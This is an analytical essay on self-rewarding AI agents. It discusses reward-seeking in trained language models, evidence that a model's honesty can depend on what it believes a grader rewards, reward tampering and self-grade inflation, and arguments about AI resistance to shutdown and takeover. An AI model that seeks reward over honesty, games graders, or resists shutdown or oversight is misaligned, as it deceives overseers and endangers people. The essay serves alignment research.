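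Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) is more hopeful about giving AIs what they want. It proposes that developers find out what an AI wants and, if providing it takes few resources, do so for as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control. Its main example is an AI that cares about the score it receives for a task. Suppose the promised score is worth 99% of the best outcome the AI could hope for, and the AI is 90% sure that the developers will keep their promise. It should then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above about 89%. A companion piece from Redwood Research, *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, describes the extreme case, in which users honestly promise an AI the maximum score whatever it does. The AI's desire for a high score then gives it no reason to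 prefer one action to another.

Such a deal works best for an agent whose interest ends with the task. A long-lived self-rewarder needs the rewards to continue, so its choice depends on the chance at each step that people will stop providing them. If that chance is 0.001, the deal is worth 500 to the patient robot, which would break it for any takeover with a better than even chance of success. If the chance is 0.00001, the robot would break the deal only for a takeover with a 99% chance of success. Few human institutions could credibly promise that much reliability to a machine, especially one that had stopped doing any work for them.

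Byrnes answers the bargaining reply more harshly in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). Europeans in the Americas could have profited from peaceful trade, he writes, but many found it more profitable to kill or enslave people and take what they had. The comparison fits an uncapped agent well but is weaker for a capped one, because once its reward is at the maximum, it gains from plunder only if plunder makes it safer than trade would.

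Bengio and colleagues note that a rogue AI would depend on human industry for energy and hardware until robots are as dexterous and common as people. An agent that got rid of people before then would lose its means of repair, so its best plan could be to keep the economy healthy and its owners content. Once machines can run the power stations and chip factories, people lose that protection, and Redwood Research accepts that payment would not reliably restrain AIs vastly more powerful than humanity.

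An agent that strong would have little to gain by attacking people, but also little to lose. Suppose people have only a one-in-a-billion chance of stopping it at each step. Removing that chance would add about a thousandth of one step's reward to the patient robot's expected total of nearly 1,000 steps' worth. With full reward coming in and nothing else to do, it would still attack if the attempt had less than about a one-in-a-million chance of backfiring. If the risk was higher, it would leave people alone. The agent's calculation doesn't count the harm to people, and neither Dewey's footnote nor Cohen's six assumptions establish whether attacking people or leaving them alone would be riskier for the agent.

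## Whether trained AI systems want reward at all

Dewey's agent wants reward because formula (1) defines it that way. AI companies instead train neural networks by adjusting their numerical weights in response to rewards, and nobody directly specifies what the finished network will pursue. The calculations about bolts and takeovers therefore apply to a trained system only if training happens to produce one that chooses its actions to get future reward.

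### How a reward changes a network

Suppose engineers train the cleaning robot instead of programming it to plan. At each step its network gives every possible action a probability, and the robot picks one at random according to those probabilities. A training program then adjusts the weights, $\theta$. In the simplest case, where each action brings its reward at once, the adjustment is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

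Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the network assigned to $a$, the action it took in situation $s$, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ points in the direction that raises this probability fastest. The reward is $r$, the baseline $b$ is usually an average of recent rewards, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The update makes an action more likely if its reward was above the baseline and less likely if it was below. This policy-gradient rule is called REINFORCE.

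Suppose the robot can only vacuum or idle, and a single weight $z$ sets the probability of vacuuming, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. It starts at $z = 0$, so $p = 0.5$, with a step size of 1 and a baseline of 0.3. If the robot vacuums and earns 0.5, $z$ goes up by $(0.5 - 0.3) \times 0.5 = 0.1$. If it idles and earns nothing, $z$ goes up by 0.15, because idling earned less than the baseline. Either way, the robot becomes a little more likely to vacuum next time.

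The network never predicted a reward or compared two futures. The number $r$ went to the training program, and the network may never have received it as an input. Unlike a robot that follows formula (1), this one vacuums because vacuuming was rewarded in the past, not because it expects a reward.

The two behave the same in the corridor until somebody leaves the casing open with the counter in reach. The planner then works out that writing a 1 to the counter would give it more reward than cleaning. The trained robot has no habit for this situation, so it probably keeps vacuuming. It would learn to write 1s only if it happened to write one while the training program was still running.

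Some trained systems are more complex and learn to predict reward, then search for the actions with the highest predicted reward, which is formula (1) on a small scale. A large network trained by the plain update could also develop a planner, since planning is a good way to earn reward. The update strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action, whether it was a reflex or a calculation about reward.

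### A reward that never varies

Suppose the trained robot now rigs its counter so that every reward is 1. If each new baseline is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest reward, the gap between reward and baseline, $r - b$, shrinks by a tenth at every step. It starts at 0.7 and falls below 0.004 after 50 steps. While the baseline catches up, the updates reinforce the robot's current behavior, including the rigging. After that, the updates are practically zero, so the robot keeps whatever habits it has.

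Without a baseline, a constant reward of 1 strengthens every action the robot takes. These updates cancel out on average, but a chance run of the same action can still become a habit.

Constant reward is a known practical problem in training language models. Many models learn by a method called GRPO, which generates several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all the answers earn the same reward, every difference from the average is zero. *OLMo 3 Think*, a set of notes on the training of the open model Olmo 3, reports that its developers drop such prompts because they carry no learning signal.

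So a trained system with a full counter need not become the addict people often imagine or start collecting power stations, as Dewey's agent does. If it was cleaning floors when the reward became constant, it keeps cleaning floors. But a constant reward also doesn't remove what training has already produced. If that included a planner that wanted reward, the planner would remain and would have the reasons Dewey described to protect its counter.

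A system that sets its own reward during training doesn't necessarily reach this frozen state. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, rate each of its own answers from 0 to 9 and used the rating as the answer's reward. Training lasted 600 steps and compared 16 answers to each prompt. Most prompts were questions about the model itself. Zhong rewarded the rating reply only for giving a valid number, so nothing directly encouraged the model to rate itself generously.

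All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but each produced a different result. Some of the resulting models claimed humanlike feelings, one called itself the Guardian Angel of China, and others produced strings of hyphenated words. One learned to say in its answers that they deserved "a full Band 10/10". Small differences between ratings were enough to make the runs diverge. Zhong calls this mostly a toy project, and a model with two billion weights may be too weak to plan for reward. Still, the project directly tested an AI in charge of its own reward, and the runs did not converge on a common goal.

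### Goals other than reward

Omohundro, whose list of useful resources Dewey borrowed, didn't expect rational agents to reward themselves. In *The basic AI drives* he predicted that they would guard against "counterfeit utility", a high score without the thing the score is supposed to measure. An agent that wants to win chess games can see that faking its record wouldn't win any, so it has a reason not to tamper with its scoring and to stop others from doing so.

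This is consistent with Dewey's footnote. Omohundro's chess player has a goal in the world, while the goal of Dewey's agent is the reward signal itself, so a signal of 1 meets that goal even if it comes from tampering. Omohundro and Dewey would disagree only about which kind of agent people are likely to build.

Tomasik (2014) makes a similar argument, starting from animals. Most people would refuse to plug into a machine that made them falsely believe their family was thriving, because by their present values the family would be worse off. An AI with a detailed model of the world and a goal defined over that world should refuse for the same reason. Tomasik thinks whether an AI would refuse depends on roughly the distinction that Everitt and colleagues later drew between realistic and hedonistic agents. Simpler learners might wirehead by accident, as when a light-seeking robot presses itself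 against a bulb forever, but they would generally get stuck and accomplish little.

Tomasik calls this argument speculative. He says he has heard of real AIs that wireheaded themselves, and he allows that wireheading may be more common than armchair reasoning suggests. He also doesn't think an AI that avoids wireheading is safe. He expects AIs with almost any goal about the world to spread into space, partly to gain computing power and partly to protect themselves. If he is right, a machine that doesn't want reward may have more use for resources than one that does.

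Both arguments assume that the agent already has a goal in the world. Alex Turner's essay "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022) tries to explain why training would give it one. Turner argues from the update rule that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, so what a network learns depends on which computations were running at the time. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) repeats Turner's example of a robot that picks up trash. When the robot detects trash near the center of its view, a motor routine grabs the object. Reward strengthens this link between detecting trash and grabbing it, but nothing in the link refers to reward.

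As such a robot gets smarter, Turner expects it to get better at putting trash away. It may eventually discover a button that delivers reward directly. If it understands its own training, it can predict that pressing the button would train it to press the button more and care less about trash, so it leaves the button alone. Turner thinks the same reasoning protects most goals a network might have learned by then. He doesn't rule out trained agents that care about reward, and he expects capable ones to have some weaker, secondary concern for it.

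Experiments with small agents support Turner's point that rewarding a behavior doesn't determine what the agent will pursue. In a well-known example, a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that the most salient features of the training tasks drove what the agents did in those environments.

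But those agents could not observe reward. A language model's pretraining data may include thousands of documents about rewards, tests and graders, and the coding tasks later used in its reinforcement learning contain many clues about how they will be graded. For such a model, the grader could be one of the salient features.

### Why training might still produce a reward-seeker

A *grader* here is the automated process that scores a model's output and so determines its reward. The main reply to Turner is that guessing what the grader will score highly helps with almost every task. Habits like grabbing trash or checking array indices each help with one kind of task, but a model that considers how its output will be scored can do better at both.

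The robot's single weight shows how such a habit could spread. Let $p$ now be the probability that a model thinks about the grader before it answers, and let $R_1$ and $R_0$ be its average rewards with and without that thought. Averaged over what the model might do, one update changes $z$ by

$$\alpha\,p\,(1-p)\,(R_1 - R_0)$$

If the thought is helpful but rare, it spreads slowly at first. With a step size of 1, an advantage of 0.5 and a starting probability of 1 in 10,000, the average change is only 0.00005. If the thought makes no difference to the reward, training makes it neither more nor less likely. So a model that does good work because it cares about the user and one that does equally good work because it expects a good score earn the same reward, and training doesn't favor either. This limits the reply to Turner, since training favors reward-seeking only where it earns more than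 the alternative. And once a model has become reward-seeking, more training on tasks where both models behave well won't change that.

Training on more varied tasks should favor a general habit of thinking about the grader over narrow tricks that each work on one kind of task. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10,000 updates. If they are split evenly among 10 kinds of task, the trick for each kind has 1,000 updates in which to develop. With 1,000 kinds, each trick has only 10, while the general habit can still develop over all 10,000.

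Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, turns this kind of reasoning into a general framework. It quantitatively describes the training pressures that make a trait, meaning any recognizable tendency of a model, more or less common during reinforcement learning. Van der Weij and colleagues tested this description on real training runs. They want such measurements to let researchers test arguments about how traits spread, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

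*Physics of RL*, a post based on a mathematical toy model, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the toy model, reward-seeking can still prevail in an AI that is less likely to think about reward at the start, but the training has to be more varied. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the required variety by about the same factor.

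Companies have good reason to train on varied tasks, since variety tends to make models more useful. They also compare training runs and keep those that score well, which adds a second round of selection for whatever raises scores. Turner's reply about the button still partly applies here, because a model with a firm goal might try to keep training from replacing it. But the simplest way for the model to avoid being changed is to score well, and to do that it also has to work out what the grader will reward.

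These arguments are about which traits spread, and they offer little evidence about what the successful trait is. It could be only a tendency to think about how the current answer will be scored, whereas Formula (1) also requires the model to care about scores far in the future.

### Models that grade themselves

The self-grading experiment by Africa and Ting illustrates the difference between wanting reward and having been shaped by it. In each of 500 rounds, the model answered a prompt and then graded its answer, and the training update applied to both steps. Models whose grades set their reward saw the same prompts as models whose grades didn't count, so any extra grade inflation in the first group must come from the link between grade and reward.

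That link produced the summaries with nearly perfect grades and almost no measured quality. The effect was weaker on tasks with clearer right and wrong answers. When models judged whether a film review was positive, their grades exceeded their accuracy by only about 0.20. Mistral-7B inflated its grades but still got about 75% of its single-digit sums right. Africa and Ting suggest that a sufficiently capable model might treat honest work and inflated grades as two sources of reward it can add together.

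Africa and Ting's theorem describes an agent that picks the action with the highest expected reward. Their results fit this theorem and the plain update rule equally well. Whenever a model happened to write a high grade, it received a high reward, and the training program made high grades more likely. No model had to know that grades and rewards were connected. Africa and Ting report that their models exploited the grading only when training directly encouraged them to. They warn that a more aware model might inflate its grades even when the grades don't set its reward, for instance to influence whether its developers deploy it. If a model did so without being trained to, that would be much better evidence of planning.

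The same caution applies to *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, which appeared at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. It put language models through four "vulnerability games", each with a loophole in its scoring. One game allowed reward tampering and another relied on self-evaluation. The models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to, but again, the update rule would produce the same behavior in a system with no interest in reward.

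Alex Meinke, a researcher at Apollo, has complained that people keep confusing reward-hacking with reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) defines a model as *reward-hacking* if it does something its designers didn't intend and earns a high reward for it. A model is *reward-seeking* if it reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on that reasoning. The well-known game-playing agent that learned to steer its boat in circles, collecting points instead of finishing the race, was reward-hacking, although it had no concept of reward. A model that decides not to fake its test results because the grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves well.

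### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A reward-seeker can behave well, so counting bad actions won't identify it. In the Apollo Research and OpenAI study *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead changed what a model believed about its grader and recorded whether its behavior changed too.

Telling a model in its prompt what the grader likes can work as a test of reward-seeking. In an example from the summary of *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. But models often suspect a test. One chose the users' preference over the grader's because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice, which makes its answer useless as a measurement. More generally,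 OpenAI notes elsewhere that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioral tests.

Højmark and colleagues instead trained the belief into the model. They had a language model write thousands of fictional articles, memos and papers describing a world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader rewards one style of code while users prefer another. They then trained each copy of the model under study on about 9,200 of these documents. The documents described what graders and users prefer but not how AI models respond, so that the model couldn't just imitate a response.

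A single belief would have been ambiguous. If a model learns that the grader likes double quotation marks and starts using them, it may have inferred that users like them too. So the researchers trained two copies of each model with opposite beliefs and compared them:

$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users want not-}f) - R(\text{grader wants not-}f,\ \text{users want } f)$$

Here $R$ is how often the copy's code has the feature $f$. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The features were harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The same comparison worked with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law in place of users.

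To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. For the grader-pleasing version, the gap between the grader and users on one feature was 81 percentage points. But in three of four sets of tasks, the results for the user-pleasing version slightly favored the grader over users. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that version, partly because the original model already leaned toward the grader. That is plausible, but it leaves some doubt about how well the method can detect a weak tendency to please users.

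They then applied it to four snapshots, or *checkpoints*, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's lead over all three rivals grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The gaps between the rivals changed much less, though one would expect them to grow too if later checkpoints had merely absorbed the documents better. The increase in the grader's lead was clear on short programming tasks and smaller or uncertain on some others.

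In a more worrying test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
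|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise at nearly the higher rate before it read any of the documents. Believing that the grader rewards finishing made little difference, but the model became almost reliable when it believed that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern. An overseer who saw only the 9% figure would think well of this model, but its honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded.

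A rough check from outside OpenAI comes from versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. On one feature of style unrelated to cheating, the average gap in the grader's favor rose with this training from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Learning to cheat seems to have made both models more attentive to graders in general, though Kimi much less so.

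The effect may not be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, LessWrong contributor vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce it, which would fit the argument about variety, but one run of o3 and one of Olmo aren't enough to tell. Meinke, who co-wrote the o3 study, writes that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. The published comparisons support this for some models and some kinds of task.

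Højmark and colleagues also collect evidence from inside other models. An Anthropic monitor that reads a model's internal activity found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the model never mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behavior changed and its reward fell. These findings are hard to reconcile with a strong reading of Turner's essay, in which reward plays no part in a model's thinking. They fit Turner's milder forecast of a secondary interest in reward, but don't show how strong that interest is.

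### Wanting a high score today

The o3 experiment comes closest of these results to formula (1), because the model's beliefs about what would earn a reward changed what it did. But this behavior is still far from that of a self-rewarder. Any reward for using single quotation marks to satisfy a grader comes within the same task, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would give up reward now to receive more next month.

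It is also uncertain what these models want. Meinke sometimes prefers the terms "score-seeking" and "grader-sycophancy", because the model may be trying to please an imagined judge without thinking about its training reward. A model that wants a judge's approval might not value a number it wrote into memory itself. The definition that Højmark and colleagues use deliberately includes models that seek approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Such a model has its own reasons to keep operating, but a guaranteed supply of reward would not satisfy it.

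Redwood Research calls these neighboring motives "fitness-seeking". Its *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several of them are at least as plausible as a desire for reward in particular. It describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward on its current episode, meaning the task at hand. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, also from Redwood Research, says that such an AI cares only about the reward for its current actions, so different copies of it generally don't share a goal, and many could be satisfied with modest resources. It still predicts that vastly superhuman versions would be extremely dangerous.

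An AI like that resembles the impatient robot, which wouldn't give anything up for a bolt, more than the patient one. Researchers could test whether any trained model is more patient by offering it a choice between a high score now and a lower one that keeps its grader running for longer. Neither the o3 study nor the self-grading experiments included such a choice, so they don't show whether any of these models would want its reward to continue indefinitely.

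## How self-reward bears on resistance to shutdown

Researchers predicted that capable AI systems would resist shutdown well before anyone tested for it in a laboratory. They usually argued, without mentioning reward, that an agent with almost any goal can do more for that goal if it stays in operation. Many objections to this argument don't count against Dewey's footnote, even though it looks like one more case of the same argument, because a self-rewarder's reason for staying on comes directly from what it wants.

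### Shutdown as a dead end

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the argument its standard form, the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Bostrom argues that certain things would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These include self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. The list overlaps heavily with Omohundro's drives, but Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading. People file tax returns because not filing would interfere with other things they want, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to file.

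Bostrom argues that if an agent's goal extends into the future, the agent can usually help to achieve it by still being around. But he adds that software can copy itself or move to another computer, so a software agent mainly needs its *goal* to survive and may not care much about any particular machine. An AI that wants paperclips could let someone switch it off if a copy elsewhere carried on making them.

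Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalize part of this mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They describe the world as a Markov decision process, which is a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. Shutdown is a *terminal state*, where every action leads back to the same state. They ask what the best policies have in common when the reward function is unknown.

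Suppose the cleaning robot has three states it can stay in for good: in a charging bay, in a storeroom or switched off. One gives a reward of 3 per step, another 2 and another 0, and the robot cares only about its average reward in the long run. There are six ways to assign the rewards to the states. Being off gets the 3 in two of them, so the robot avoids shutdown in the other four. With 100 such states and 100 different rewards, it would avoid shutdown in 99% of the assignments. Turner and colleagues use this kind of count when they write about "most reward functions". They take any reward function, shuffle which state gets which reward, and compare how many of the shuffled versions favor each option.

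By the same count, the robot avoids settling in the storeroom in four cases out of six. The theorem covers any single place where an agent could stay forever, but it doesn't rule out passing through one. Shutdown differs only in that the robot can't leave it. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a "game over" state for good, while a living player can still reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favor staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

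They define an agent's power in a state $s$ as how well it could do from there, averaged over possible reward functions $R$:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the highest total reward the agent can expect from that state. The formula leaves out $R(s)$, the reward for the agent's current state, because the agent can't affect it. The fraction converts the total into an amount per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. A robot that can choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers.

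These results cover agents that act perfectly in a fully visible world. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extends them to any agent whose choices depend on the expected utility of outcomes. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, considers what a trained agent does in a situation it never met in training. Many goals fit the training equally well. If one of them makes shutdown the best choice in the new situation, we can swap its rewards for shutdown and for some state the agent can keep returning to. The new goal fits the training just as well, and a patient enough agent with this goal avoids shutdown. If there are $n$ such states to swap with, $n/(n+1)$ of the goals avoid shutdown.

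The conclusion is about what agents tend to do, and "tend" can mean several things. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) calls a preference *weakly* convergent if a randomly generated agent is at least as likely to act on it as against it, *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent is certain to. Counting reward functions can support a claim about likelihood, but we usually have to know an agent's goal to be certain what it will do.

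### One goal instead of most goals

We do know a self-rewarder's goal, so counting how many possible goals would give it reason to avoid shutdown can understate the danger. The rigged robot gets 1 in every state where it is running with its counter intact, and 0 when it is off. Suppose it could stay for good in any of ten states, nine running and one off. If we shuffle the rewards as Turner and colleagues do, only one of the ten possible assignments gives the 0 to the off state. In the other nine, the robot gets 1 for being off and has no reason to avoid shutdown. But the actual robot has the one assignment in which shutdown is the worst outcome, and the other nine have no effect on what it does.

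Being off is also worse for the robot than for a typical agent in the theorem. Under formula (1), the robot receives no more rewards after shutdown, so its future is worth nothing. In the theorem, the off state has a random reward, like every other state, so a machine that is off can still have a power of 1/2.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, provides a general statement that fits this case closely. Clark treats people's ability to override an AI as a cost to whatever the AI is trying to do. Let $X^*$ be how much of its goal the agent expects to achieve if nobody ever intervenes, $v$ the chance that somebody does, and $L$ the average loss when that happens. The agent then expects to achieve

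$$X^* - vL$$

An agent whose goal requires it to operate for some length of time achieves less if it is stopped early, whatever the goal is. Clark admits that this claim is "nearly analytic" once all its conditions are in place, meaning that it almost follows from the definitions alone. Suppose that accidents alone would give the patient robot a hazard of 0.001 and that people raise it to 0.01. $X^*$ is then about 500 and the robot's actual prospects are worth 91, so the robot loses about 409 steps of reward because people are free to switch it off.

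Clark exempts goals that an agent can delegate, or achieve by starting a process that finishes without it. This covers many goals. An AI that wants paperclips, for example, can build an automatic factory and may then not care whether it is switched off. A self-rewarder can't delegate this way. Another machine could clean the floors for a self-rewarding robot, but that machine's reward wouldn't count toward the robot's total. Bostrom's point about copies helps only if the robot counts a copy's reward as its own, and Dewey's formula doesn't settle whether it would, because the formula describes a single stream of observations and rewards. So a self-rewarder may have more reason to keep itself running than an agent with an ordinary goal.

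The argument also requires the agent to see no benefit in being overridden. An agent that is unsure of its goal might learn something from the people who stop it, and one that makes mistakes might want people to catch them. The robot is certain of its goal, so it has nothing to learn that way. It might benefit from a technician who noticed a loose wire, but a technician who looked that closely would probably find the rigged counter too.

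Clark lists four ways an agent that wants fewer interventions might respond to them: complying, becoming indispensable, influencing the people who hold the switch, and removing those people. The agent weighs the benefits and drawbacks of each, and if no alternative to complying is worthwhile, being overridden is only "a regret". Much of Clark's paper concerns an AI that sincerely aims at human welfare. Such an AI can't gain by destroying humanity, but it might still manipulate its few overseers, because harming them hardly changes the welfare of a whole population. Clark notes that this argument fails if living under accountable oversight is itself part of everyone's welfare. A self-rewarder doesn't count anyone's welfare, so it would choose among all four responses only by their effect on its reward.

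### Objections that depend on an unknown goal

The most systematic criticism of the general thesis comes from Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and draws her desires at random. Every way the world might turn out, $W$, gets a random score $D(W)$, and Sia picks the action $A$ with the highest expected score:

$$\sum_W D(W)\,P_A(W)$$

where $P_A(W)$ is how likely she thinks $W$ is if she does $A$. The scores all have the same average, are as likely to fall above it as below it by any given amount, and don't depend on one another. In a single choice between any two actions, Sia is then exactly as likely to prefer either. If the choice is between staying on and shutting down, that means even odds.

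Some biases do appear in more complicated decisions. With more than two options, Sia is somewhat more likely to pick one that leaves little to chance, because an option with many possible results tends to have a middling expected score. She also favors choices that lead to further choices. Suppose she can take one prize now or wait and choose from four others, and all five scores come from the same distribution. She takes the first only if it is the best of the five, which happens 20% of the time. She also tends to keep her present desires. In Gallow's simplest example, changing them leads to one fixed outcome, while keeping them lets her choose the better of two. If the scores of all three outcomes have identical distributions, she is twice as likely to keep her desires as to change them.

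Gallow finds no general bias toward self-preservation. Sia's preference for further choices resembles Turner and colleagues' result, but it can lead her to risk her life. Suppose she can either take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. With random desires, she is likely to play, because playing leads to many more possible futures than the safe option.

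A self-rewarder would take the safe option at once, because it doesn't value further choices for their own sake and every round puts all its future reward at risk. Gallow's result is a problem for anyone who predicts self-preservation without knowing what an agent wants, but it doesn't apply to an agent whose reward ends when it is shut down. Clark makes a similar reply for any goal that takes time, but concedes that showing an incentive's direction doesn't show its strength.

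Gallow also argues that something can be useful without being worth what it takes to get, and this point does apply. Being a billionaire would help him achieve many things, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because the time it would take is worth more to him than the money. Likewise, the bolt would be useful to the impatient robot, but the robot won't give up a single step of reward for it.

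*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes another item on Bostrom's list, goal preservation, arguing that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals. This could matter for a technician who wants to reprogram an AI rather than switch it off. But an agent that follows formula (1) predicts how much reward it would collect after being reprogrammed and chooses accordingly, whether or not rationality requires it to.

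In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues against predicting an agent's behavior by counting the reward functions that would lead to it. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, and if blackmail and murder were added to the options, most ways of shuffling the values would make him a criminal. This doesn't make him any more likely to rob her. Likewise, an AI that has learned reasonable values from its training might be far from wanting to avoid shutdown, no matter how many shuffled versions of those values would make it want to.

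He also shows that the count depends on how the states are modeled. In his example, the off state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, most reward functions favor going there. Either this makes dangerous agents easy to pacify, or a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland is much like being off, in which case the number of states is weak evidence about shutdown.

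Both criticisms seem right about the general thesis, but neither affects the self-rewarder, because its motive doesn't come from a count. The robot wouldn't regard Dreamland as like being off, because its counter could stay at 1 there. It would enter willingly if Dreamland were safer than the corridor. But somebody has to power the computer that runs Dreamland, so the robot would still care whether that person could turn the computer off.

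Thorstad's broadest objection is that agents have many goals. Money would be useful to him, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An introverted agent has no other goals to restrain it, but a trained model that wants other things besides reward might be restrained by them. For example, bolting the hatch is worth at most about 409 steps of reward to the patient robot, so it would leave the hatch alone if it also counted locking people out as a loss of 500.

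### What a shutdown request changes

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) makes a different objection, to Thornley's work on shutdown buttons. In Thornley's model, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone or make someone more or less likely to press it. One of the theorems shows that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the button will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing it. Most of the assumptions are standard in decision theory. Thorstad mainly disputes the assumption that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards.

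He points out that nobody in this model has asked the agent to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. A request could change an AI's choice in two ways. First, people rarely demand a shutdown without a reason, so the AI should consider it more likely that carrying on will end in disaster. Second, an AI that respects people's wishes would rather obey a request than work around it.

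This is a good reason to expect better behavior from an AI that cares about the consequences for people or about what they want, but a self-rewarder cares about neither. Formula (1) only adds up rewards, so the agent is indifferent to whether it tampered with a button, as Thornley assumes. A warning that its actions will lead to disaster matters to the agent only if the disaster would also stop its reward.

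Such an agent treats the request mainly as evidence that it is more likely to be stopped. Suppose the patient robot put its chance of being stopped at 1% per step, and the request raises that estimate to 10%. Its expected total reward falls from 91 to about 10. Before the request, it needed about an 18% chance of success to gamble on fitting the bolt in one step, but now it needs only about 2%. A request that would persuade Thorstad's well-meaning agent to stop makes this one more reckless, because it has less to lose.

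The robot might still comply if it cannot keep the technician out and resisting would only make the shutdown come sooner. In that case, its best plan is to do as it is told and collect its reward until it is shut down.

### Two objections that remain

Even an agent that is certain to resist shutdown might not do much harm. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* separates three claims: that power would help agents reach their goals, that they will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would accumulate resources at everyone else's expense, but their theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Dewey's footnote also leaves a gap between resisting shutdown and doing serious harm.

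Bostrom tries to fill the gap by imagining an agent that resembles a self-rewarder, a superintelligence that cares only about what happens inside one small volume of space. He argues that it would still gather resources from far outside that volume to calculate better uses for the space and build stronger defenses around it. Once it can build space probes that copy themselves, a single launch could bring in the resources of many star systems, so expansion could be worthwhile even if each new defense added very little. Discounting the future would not stop it either, because the agent discounts the future downsides of another probe at the same rate as its benefits.

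The few bytes that hold a reward counter are about as small a volume as anyone could care about, so the comparison is close. But Bostrom's argument depends on expansion requiring very few resources. He acknowledges that agents without the technology, or with equally powerful competitors, may not find it worthwhile. The argument is also much stronger for empty space than for inhabited territory, because people can fight back and an agent that is already nearly safe would risk a lot in a fight.

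The other objection is that nobody may ever build an agent of this kind. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad criticizes Krakovna and Kramar for treating all goals that fit the training as equally likely. A person who finds an unattended albino snake knows not to steal it without special training on albino snakes. Modern AI systems similarly learn general features such as theft, and might learn from other cases that they should honor a shutdown request. Turner and colleagues concede that real reward functions aren't arbitrary, because designers usually try to specify good ones.

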